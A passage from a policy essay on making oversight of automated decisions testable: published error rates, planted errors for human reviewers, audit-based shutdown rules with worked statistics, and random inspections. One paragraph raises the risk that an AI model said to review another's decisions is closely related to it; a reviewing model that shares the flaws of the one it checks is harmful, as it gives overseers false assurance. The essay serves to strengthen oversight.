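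### Duties that someone can test

A regulator can easily confirm that an organisation has appointed and trained a reviewer. Finding out whether the reviewer catches errors takes more work, and few laws require anyone to do it:

| Duty | What exists in law | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Publish error rates | US states' payment error rates for food assistance | Similar figures for fraud flags, credit refusals and tenant reports |
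| Plant errors among reviewers' files | No general duty under the AI Act or GDPR | Regular tests, with a minimum catch rate |
| Stop below a set accuracy | AI Act duty to suspend a system that may endanger health, safety or rights, without a number | An error limit fixed in advance |
| Independent inspection | Federal rechecks of food assistance cases, and regulators' powers to demand information | Routine inspections of reviewers at work |
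| Approval before use | Cambridge's rule on surveillance technology | Green's two stages for all important government algorithms |

Airport security already uses planted errors. X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into pictures of real bags and record whether the screener notices. With 200 planted errors, an inspector could estimate the share of errors an office catches to within about seven percentage points.

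A rule for switching off an inaccurate system has to allow for chance variation in audit results. For example, an agency might have to switch its system off if more than 4% of decisions are wrong, and audit 500 decisions a month. If it switches the system off whenever it finds 21 or more errors, it will do so by mistake in about 8% of months when the true error rate is 3%, and will leave the system running in about 18% of months when the true rate is 5%. The agency would do better to pause new refusals when it finds 21 or more errors, audit another 1,000 decisions within a week, and switch the system off if the error rate across both audits is still above 4%.

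Inspectors should choose the files themselves, since an agency that picks its own sample can leave out the embarrassing ones. They may also need to check claims that one AI model independently reviews another's decisions. Bauer cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that sorted 58 models into families with 94% accuracy without seeing their training data. An inspector could use such a method to test whether a lender's reviewing model is closely related to the model it reviews.

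Inspecting every organisation each year would be expensive, but a regulator could inspect a random sample. If inspections always found the breach and led to the maximum fine, a one-in-ten chance of inspection each year would be enough to make the lender in the earlier example hire its reviewers.
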